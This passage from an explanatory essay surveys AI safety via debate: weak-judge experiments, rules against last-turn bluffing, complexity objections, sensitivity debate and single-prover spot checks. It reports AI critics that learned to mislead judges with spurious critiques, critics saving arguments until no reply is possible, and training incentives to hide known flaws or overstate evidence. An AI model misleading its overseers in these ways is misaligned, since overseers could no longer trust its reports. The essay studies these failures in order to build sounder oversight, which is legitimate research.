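| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The changes in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. The gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt.

In the last two pairings, the judges summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The critics in those pairings were also no better than the judges at recognising correct solutions, so they had little to offer. Elasky and colleagues think debate helps only if the critic is better at this than the judge and the judge checks what the critic says. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the experiment can't show how much each matters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) give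 a simpler version in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post they rewrote in June after adding maths problems. They say debate helps if the judge is capable enough.

In the three successful pairings, judges accepted incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The critics made up few objections, and most of their mistakes were failures to object. This is the opposite of what Bob learned at Google DeepMind, probably because these critics could agree with the proposer and were not trained to win.

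People can benefit from debate too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about unfamiliar science and technology. The share of human judges who chose the correct claim rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but didn't rise when they questioned a single adviser instead. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. These debaters weren't trained against their judges either, so they had no opportunity to learn what would mislead each judge.

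### The advantage of speaking last

In the propose-critique-decide format, one model proposes a solution, another criticises it and a judge rules. Kenton and colleagues discuss another 2026 experiment, which trained Qwen3-30B-A3B in this format on easier maths problems. The proposer's solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious critiques, and the problem grew worse during training. The proposer can evidently improve even while the judge's verdicts get worse.

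A critic with the final turn can hold back its strongest criticism until the proposer can no longer answer. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* describes critics doing this and proposes a rule from American policy debate, where speakers may not introduce new arguments in their final speeches. Elasky, commenting on the post, suggested a version for AI debates in which each side sets out its whole case first and any later argument has to answer something new. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses a similar rule in its debates about who committed the crime in detective stories. In the last two of their six turns, the debaters may reinterpret the evidence but not add to it.

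Elasky mentioned two other remedies. The debaters could speak simultaneously, so that neither could adapt to what the other says in that round, although both could still save arguments for the last round. Or, as in the 2020 rules, either debater could give up a little of its reward to add a round and answer a last-minute bluff.

These remedies would work less well against a complexity objection, though this is an inference, since nobody appears to have tried them on one. Simultaneous speeches stop the critic from adapting, but a critic can say "this is too complex to check" about almost any long argument without adapting. A ban on late arguments would force Bob to object early and give Alice time to reply, but her reply would probably explain more steps, which would lengthen the argument and give Bob something new to object to. An extra round helps Alice only if she can use it to show that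 her argument is sound, and she can't show that by explaining a few more steps of a thousand-step argument.

### Would training favour the objection?

Because the objection needs no evidence, training would probably favour it wherever judges accept it too readily. This is also an inference, but it fits how Bob is rewarded and what he learned to do with other weak objections.

Suppose Alice's solution is correct, and the judge votes against her 5% of the time if Bob concedes and 20% of the time if he calls the solution too complex. Objecting raises Bob's average reward from 0.05 to 0.20, so he would learn to object to correct solutions even though the judge would usually overrule him.

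Now suppose the solution is flawed and Bob can find the flaw. If pointing it out wins 70% of the votes and the complexity objection wins 60%, he still does better by pointing it out. If the complexity objection wins 80%, he would learn to stop mentioning flaws that he can see. The judge would then be worse off than without the rule, because it would lose criticism that it could have checked. (All these percentages are invented.)

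A word limit wouldn't prevent this, because the objection takes one sentence. It might even make the objection more attractive, since a subtle flaw takes longer to explain.

The main evidence on the other side is that the Google DeepMind judge's verdicts stayed reliable for longer with Bob, the critic, than without him, even though he objected to almost everything. The judge rejected most of his quibbles, so objections that are easy to make don't have to ruin a debate. But it succeeded by working through the mathematics, which it can't do when an argument really is too long to check. It might then accept Bob's objections as readily as the weakened judge did. Or it might ignore every complexity objection, in which case he would gain nothing by making them and obfuscated arguments would stand, as they did under the 2019 rules.

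### An experiment that would test the rule

No known experiment has let a debater object that an argument is too complex and required the judge to rule on that objection. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in some early runs, but these did no better than training without a critic. The prover-estimator method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues doesn't require the judge to rule on whether an argument is too complex. Guan and Hou tried to train models with that method but left a test using arguments with hidden flaws to later work.

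A direct test would need sound and flawed arguments of the same length and style. The researchers would have to know which arguments were flawed, and critics would have to be unable to find the flaws. The sound arguments should be ones in which a critic would have noticed a mistake. The researchers could check this beforehand by planting errors in copies and counting how many a critic finds.

Researchers could add a harder set of cases, based on the RSA-2048 example, in which sound and dishonest arguments look identical. The dishonest argument in that example, that no range contains a factor, would be sound if the number were prime. The debaters, unlike the judge, would know which numbers were prime, but they couldn't find the factors of the others. Any sound arguments rejected in this set would show the harm the rule does when a correct argument can't be checked.

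The researchers would then train one pair of debaters with the complexity objection allowed and another with it forbidden, using the same judge for both. They would count how many flawed arguments the judge accepted and how many sound ones it rejected. The table gives invented results for equal numbers of sound and flawed arguments:

| | Flawed arguments accepted | Sound arguments rejected |
|---|---|---|
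| Objection forbidden | 60% | 10% |
| Objection allowed, unhelpful result | 30% | 40% |
| Objection allowed, helpful result | 30% | 15% |

In the second row, the judge accepts half as many flawed arguments as before but makes just as many mistakes overall, because it now rejects sound arguments more often too. If a study counted only the flawed arguments accepted, this would look like a success.

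The researchers could also attach the same objection to arguments at random. If the judge did equally well with random objections, the critic's choice of when to object would not be helping the judge. They would need to repeat the measurements throughout training, since critics may at first object mainly to flawed arguments and later learn to object to all of them. They should also track Alice's answers, since she might learn to give shorter arguments that the judge can check, or she might give up correct answers that she can't defend briefly.

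The maths experiments at Google DeepMind already used problems with known answers, a fixed judge and a critic trained to win. But the arguments were too short to test objections about complexity. The judge could solve two-thirds of the problems by itself, so it seldom had to decide whether a solution was too complex to check.

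## October 2026: an objection whose truth can be calculated

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, designed a debate in which the critic, Bob, can win without pointing to a flaw in Alice's argument. He may object that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in her sub-claims, and if he is right, she loses at once. The judge doesn't have to take Bob's word for anything, because anyone can calculate whether he is right using only statements Alice has already made.

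This comes closer to the proposed rule for complexity objections than any of the earlier methods. A dishonest critic can still raise the objection without good reason, as in 2020, but now the calculation will show that the objection is false. However, the calculation doesn't measure complexity, so a huge argument can pass the test and a fairly short one can fail it.

### The rules

Li and colleagues imagine an AI system that has carried out a social science research project. Alice defends the finished paper, and one dispute is about whether a statistical assumption in it is justified. Suppose everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. For each published paper, Alice then has a sub-claim that the paper is correct and supports the assumption.

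Before the debate, the parties settle the rule for combining sub-claims (in this case, a majority vote), the number of levels *d*, and a limit ρ on sensitivity. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She divides it into sub-claims and says whether each one is true. If the combining rule, applied to these answers, doesn't give the answer she is defending, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the result is above ρ, she loses.
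4. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice must now defend her answer to that sub-claim, and the debate returns to the second step.
5. After *d* levels, a person judges the last sub-claim directly. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer, and Bob wins if not.

Bob only has to understand how the sub-claims fit together. He doesn't need an opinion about whether any of them is true, whereas in the 2018 method he had to find a false one at every split.

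### How Bob calculates sensitivity

The measure is fractional block sensitivity, the number behind stability in the 2025 method. Its definition starts from Alice's answers. A set of sub-claims is sensitive if reversing her answers to everything in the set, and to nothing else, would reverse the conclusion. Each sensitive set B receives a weight *w*<sub>B</sub>. For any one sub-claim, the weights of all the sets that contain it may add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total the weights can reach:

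maximise Σ<sub>B</sub> *w*<sub>B</sub>, with *w*<sub>B</sub> ≥ 0 and Σ<sub>B containing i</sub> *w*<sub>B</sub> ≤ 1 for every sub-claim *i*

Somebody who wants to reverse the conclusion while keeping each answer as trustworthy as possible could choose a sensitive set at random, in proportion to the weights, and make the answers in that set wrong. If the total weight is 50, no single answer is wrong more than one time in 50, yet the conclusion is wrong every time. A high total weight therefore means that the conclusion can be wrong even when each answer is very likely to be right, because the errors can fall in many different places.

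The definition is a linear program, which is a problem of making a sum as large or as small as possible within limits that are also sums. Every linear program has a dual, a second problem that reaches the same number from the other direction. In this dual, the weights belong to the sub-claims:

minimise Σ<sub>i</sub> *t*<sub>i</sub>, with *t*<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0 and Σ<sub>i in B</sub> *t*<sub>i</sub> ≥ 1 for every sensitive set B

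Every sensitive set must contain a total weight of at least 1, and the aim is to achieve this with as little weight as possible. These weights tell Bob where to look. He picks sub-claim *i* with probability

*p*<sub>i</sub> = *t*<sub>i</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> *t*<sub>j</sub>

Bob shouldn't give every sub-claim the same chance of being picked. Suppose, for example, that a claim holds if a dataset is genuine and at least two of three tests are reliable, and Alice says that all four sub-claims are true. A false answer about the dataset would reverse the conclusion by itself, as would false answers about any two tests. The dataset therefore needs a weight of 1, but each test needs only 1/2. These weights add up to 2.5, so Bob picks the dataset 40% of the time and each test 20% of the time. If the conclusion is false, he has at least a 40% chance of picking a false answer, whether the fault is in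 the dataset or in two of the tests. With equal chances, he would pick the dataset only 25% of the time, so if only the dataset were fake, he would have a 25% chance of picking the false answer.

### Ninety-nine papers

Suppose there are 99 published papers and Alice says that 66 of them support the assumption. A majority is 50, so her conclusion still holds if 16 of those 66 answers are wrong, but not if 17 are. Bob gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17 and ignores the rest. The weights of any 17 of them add up to 1, as the dual requires, and the weights of all 66 add up to 66/17, or about 4. If there is no majority, at least 17 of the 66 answers are false, so Bob picks a false one at least a quarter of the time.

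Now suppose Alice says only 50 papers support the assumption. A single wrong answer would reverse the conclusion, so each of the 50 papers needs a weight of 1, and the sensitivity is 50. If the limit is 4, Bob objects and Alice loses. A claim that requires all 99 sub-claims to be true has a sensitivity of 99.

The table shows what it would cost to let each of these arguments through. It assumes that the argument has the same structure at each of three levels, which gives it 99<sup>3</sup> = 970,299 final sub-claims. (The last column is arithmetic based on the theorem below.)

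| Alice's argument | Lowest limit that lets it pass | Chance of catching a false answer in one debate | Debates needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 are true, and a majority is enough | About 4 | At least 1 in 64 | 191 |
| 50 of 99 are true, and a majority is enough | 50 | At least 1 in 125,000 | About 374,000 |
| All 99 are true, and all are necessary | 99 | At least 1 in 970,299 | About 2.9 million |

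All three arguments are the same size, and nobody could read any of them in full. But the judge can test the first with 191 debates, each of which ends in one human judgement. Random debates are worse than reading everything for the last argument, because they keep returning to sub-claims that somebody has already checked.

### Why a false answer can't stay hidden

The proof that Bob will catch a lie is short. Suppose Alice is defending a false answer and has passed both checks. If all her answers to the sub-claims were right, the combining rule would have given the right conclusion, so at least one of them is wrong. Let B be the set of all her wrong answers. Reversing exactly those answers would correct the conclusion, which makes B a sensitive set. The weights in B therefore add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ, because otherwise Bob would have objected. So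 the chance that he picks a wrong answer is

Σ<sub>i in B</sub> *t*<sub>i</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> *t*<sub>j</sub> ≥ 1/ρ

If he does, Alice is again defending a false answer, now one level down, and the same reasoning applies. Over *d* levels,

P(Alice loses) ≥ 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>

Nobody has to know which answers are in B. The bound holds whatever decomposition Alice chooses and however much computing power she has, because she must commit to her answers before Bob picks one.

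Under the completeness theorem, an honest Alice wins whatever Bob does if she can produce the sub-claims, she knows the right answer to every sub-claim that could come up, and every split stays within the limit. She never has to write out the whole tree. In the example with 99 papers and three levels, she gives 297 answers per debate.

An honest Alice who meets these conditions never loses, so one loss is enough to reject her answer. This is why running the debate many times works. It would work less well if an honest Alice sometimes lost by bad luck.

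### What changed from 2025

Chen, Li and Xun, three of the four people who developed the new protocol, had also found and corrected an error in the main theorem about prover-estimator debate. Both methods accept the same class of arguments, but they differ in what Bob does and in how strong the guarantee is.

| | Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Sensitivity debate (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What Bob contributes | Probabilities for the sub-claims | An objection, or a random choice of sub-claim |
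| How he finds his best strategy | By adapting to Alice's strategy | By the same calculation against any Alice |
| Protection against false answers | On average over the training questions | On every question, if the debate runs often enough |
| What happens to an honest Alice whose argument is too sensitive | She may earn almost nothing | She loses at once |

The new guarantee covers every question, so operators who have to act on a particular answer can test it with repeated debates, like the 191 debates in the example above.

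Li and colleagues also expect the new method to be easier to train, because each debater's best choice is to follow the rules honestly, whatever the other does (a dominant strategy). The 2025 result guarantees only a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. Guan and Hou failed to train truthful debaters with the 2025 method, but nobody has reported a similar experiment with the new rules, so the advantage is theoretical.

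The new method also gives Bob much less work when there are many sub-claims. In the July 2026 revision by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the bound on the size of his strategy under the 2025 method includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of sub-claims per split. For 99 papers, that factor has 90 digits. This is only an upper bound, and a cleverer Bob might need less, but under the new method Bob needs only 99 weights.

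Both methods require many repeated debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training with their method needs about ρ<sup>*d*</sup> debates to get a useful signal, and the number grows in the same way under the new protocol. With a limit of 4 and three levels, an Alice who always lies might still win 63 debates out of 64, while an honest Alice would win all 64, so honesty gives her only a slight advantage in any one debate.

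### What a successful objection proves

Bob can't win with a false objection, because the judge can see both the combining rule and Alice's answers. The published rules have Bob do the calculation, but he could easily prove his result to somebody who doesn't trust him. When Alice relies on 50 of 99 papers, he lists those 50 and points out that a mistake about any one of them would reverse the conclusion. The judge gives each a weight of 1 and gets a total of 50. Bob never needs to list more sets of sub-claims than there are sub-claims, by a standard property of linear programs. If his objection were false, he couldn't produce such a list, because no permitted choice of weights adds up to more than the true sensitivity.

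A successful objection does not show whether Alice's answer is correct. If exactly 50 papers really do support the assumption, it is justified under the agreed rule, yet Alice loses when she defends it. She would also lose if she argued the opposite and counted 49 papers in favour and 50 against, because one mistake would again reverse the result. It would therefore be wrong to read Bob's win as a "no".

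The limit also gives Alice a reason to exaggerate when the evidence is close. Suppose that 50 papers support the assumption and the debate has one level. If she reports 50, she is certain to lose. If she claims 66, then 16 of her answers are false, but her argument passes the test and Bob picks a false answer only 24% of the time (calculated from the rules). The theorem about false answers doesn't apply because her conclusion is true, and honesty is her best strategy only when she has an honest argument within the limit. Repeating the debate would expose her, as long as one loss counts against her answer. Training that rewards each debate separately would teach her to overstate her evidence.

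### True claims that still lose

Like the 2025 method, this one works worst on long chains of reasoning in which every step must hold. If Alice presents all the steps of a 1,000-step proof at once, its sensitivity is 1,000. She can lower this to 2 by splitting the proof into halves, then quarters, and so on. But that takes ten levels, and 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024, so the chance of catching an error hardly changes. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 3,100 debates, and a judge could read all 1,000 steps instead.

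The factoring example from 2020 shows that the limit on levels matters as well as the limit on sensitivity. Each split in the dishonest argument has a sensitivity of only 2, but the debater needs about 1,000 levels to reach a single number. If the rules allow only ten, the debater has to stop at ranges far too large for a person to judge. The honest debater's proof about the test for composite numbers might fit into ten levels. If it does, the two limits together would separate arguments that looked alike to the judge in 2020, but only because a person could have read the whole proof anyway.

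Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write their mathematical sub-claims as proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and debate only the claims that rest on uncertain evidence. This would help with many proofs, but not with a long chain of human judgements, such as a legal argument in which each step depends on how a court would read a clause.

Li and colleagues defend the limit by saying that people should distrust any argument that depends heavily on individual pieces of evidence and on imprecise human judgement. That is reasonable for a chain of 99 judgements, but sensitivity doesn't quite measure that kind of dependence. A conclusion that depends entirely on one sub-claim has a sensitivity of 1, the lowest possible for a conclusion that errors can reverse, because Bob knows exactly which sub-claim to check. Alice can't, however, rely on many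 sub-claims that must all be right.

### Why better rules would not rescue long chains

Li and colleagues prove that no other rules could do much better under their assumptions. This holds even if Bob is honest and works as one with the judge, and the two can see the whole argument tree and question Alice as much as they like. But they can learn what a person would say about a final sub-claim only by asking a person, which they may do at most *m* times.

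Suppose that every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Then, for any method the checkers use, there is a different set of human judgements that reverses the conclusion but changes their chance of accepting Alice's answer by at most

*m* / ρ<sup>*d*</sup>

This is because the sensitivities of the splits multiply down the tree, so there are effectively at least ρ<sup>*d*</sup> places where errors could be. However the checkers distribute their questions, some sensitive set gets at most a 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup> share of them. If the errors are in that set, the checkers can't detect them without asking about it.

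With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, checkers who always accept true answers and catch 95% of false ones must ask at least 61 questions. The protocol asks 191, so better rules could save at most about two-thirds of the work. For the argument in which all 99 sub-claims must hold at every level, they would have to ask more than 920,000 questions out of a possible 970,299. (These figures are arithmetic.)

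The bound holds only if the final sub-claims are all different. If all 99 links in a chain depended on the same question, one answer would settle them all. The bound also applies only to checking a given tree, so it doesn't rule out a sturdier argument for the same claim.

The assumption most open to question is that human judgement is a black box, which the debaters can query but can't look inside. Some famous results about proofs overcome similar limits by using the code of the program whose output is in dispute. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this with human judgement, which has no code to read, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption would help. They also wonder whether Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, or use his own ability to solve the problems she can solve, which the present rules ignore. If Bob recognised a false sub-claim, he could do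 better by going straight to it. Letting him do so would not harm an honest Alice, because she wins whichever sub-claim he chooses.

The bound counts every question that Bob or the judge asks. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts only the parts of a debate transcript that the judge has to inspect, and concludes that very few are enough even for complex tasks. The two results are compatible, because the judge can quickly inspect the decisive part of a transcript even if a debater needed an enormous search to find it.

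### Applying the test to real arguments

Real arguments rarely come with a rule for combining their parts. Researchers who review 99 papers give more weight to large studies, discard weak ones, and notice when several rely on the same data, instead of just counting the papers on each side. Few could write down a formula for this, and without one Bob has nothing to calculate.

Under the protocol, the parties must agree on the rule before the debate starts, and a person must be able to verify easily that it gives the right conclusion whenever the sub-claims have the right answers. The rule may refuse decompositions that are hard to verify, and a debater who proposes one loses immediately. An honest Alice can therefore lose in a second way, by presenting a valid argument in an unfamiliar form. The guarantee also fails if the parties agree on a bad rule, because correct sub-claims can then lead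 to a wrong conclusion. For example, all 66 papers may support the assumption, as Alice says, and the assumption may still be wrong.

The calculation can also be very large. A set of 99 sub-claims has about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> subsets, any of which might be sensitive. A majority vote is easy because all the papers in favour are interchangeable and can share one weight. If a rule treats each sub-claim differently, Bob may have to consider the subsets separately. This is manageable for 20 sub-claims (about a million subsets) but not for 99, unless the rule has some helpful structure. The theorems don't limit the time Bob may need.

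Inconsistent judges would also cause trouble. Li and colleagues define the right answer to a final sub-claim as whatever the judge says, so the judge in their model is never wrong. If a real judge wrongly rejected 1% of true sub-claims at random, an honest Alice would have an 85% chance of losing at least one of 191 debates, so one loss could no longer be enough to reject an answer. The operators could ask several people about each final sub-claim, or compare how often Alice loses with how often an honest debater would. The honest debater would lose 1% of the time and a dishonest one might lose only about 2.5% of the time, so telling them apart would take many more debates. These figures come from arithmetic. Mistakes that every judge makes would be worse, because repetition doesn't remove them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2024) left open whether debate could tolerate a judge who is wrong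 about some limited set of questions.

The protocol is also new, and the evidence for it is a set of proofs in a preprint. A specialist could check the proofs in an afternoon, which is some reassurance, but an earlier version of the 2025 theorem contained an error. No experiment has shown how often AI systems can put the arguments people care about into a form that passes the test.

### Spot checks without an opponent

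Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, get a similar result with one AI system and no critic. They object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of which is truthful, and that nobody can be sure of having them. In their method, a prover tries to convince a verifier that a computation gives a certain result. The computation relies on many human judgements, or on many entries in a database, and the verifier can check only a few of them.

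Their main assumption is robustness. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of those judgements are wrong. The most efficient version of the method for robust computations has four steps:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and lists every question it put to human judgement, with the answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short code calculated from the list. It can't later change the list without the code failing to match, unless it can break the cryptography.
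3. It proves, by a known cryptographic method, that the computation gives the claimed result if the answers on the list are right.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and checks the answers against real human judgement.

If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the chance that the verifier misses them all is at most

(1 − ε)<sup>2/ε</sup> ≤ 1/e<sup>2</sup> ≈ 13.5%

If a computation is robust to 1% errors, wrong answers can't affect the result when they make up less than 1% of the list. The verifier checks 200 answers, whether the list has a million entries or a billion. Repeating the procedure makes a mistake less likely.

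Chen and colleagues also describe a method that needs just one check and no robustness, but it requires the source of the answers to behave like a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere, so one random comparison nearly always exposes a false list. Programmers can extend any database into such a polynomial. It is much harder to see how this could work for human judgement, because the verifier has to ask for values at points that don't correspond to any real question.

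Li and colleagues point out that robustness is stricter than low fractional block sensitivity because it treats every answer as equally important. In the example with a dataset and three tests, one wrong answer out of four can reverse the conclusion, so the argument isn't robust to errors in a quarter of its answers. A spot-checker who chose among the four answers with equal probability would find a fake dataset 25% of the time, while Bob's weights raise that to 40%.

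The prover must also do the whole computation, and the verifier needs an exact description of it from the start. If the argument has a trillion steps, the prover must produce all of them, whereas a debater expands only the branch that Bob picks. So this method doesn't help with arguments that are too long to write out. Chen and colleagues call it an open problem to verify tasks that nobody knows how to describe as a computation.

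This method also fails on long chains. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method can efficiently verify every computation that uses a black box. The hard cases are computations whose result depends on every answer from the black box being right, because the verifier would have to check them all. This makes it less likely that the barrier Li and colleagues found is specific to debate.

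The two methods treat a fragile argument differently. Bob calculates the sensitivity at every split, and Alice loses if it is too high. The verifier in the single-prover method assumes that the computation is robust. If it is fragile, a dishonest prover can falsify a few decisive answers and will probably pass the spot checks, so someone would have to establish robustness beforehand. Chen and colleagues suggest building it in by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. They leave the question of which real tasks are robust enough to experiments.
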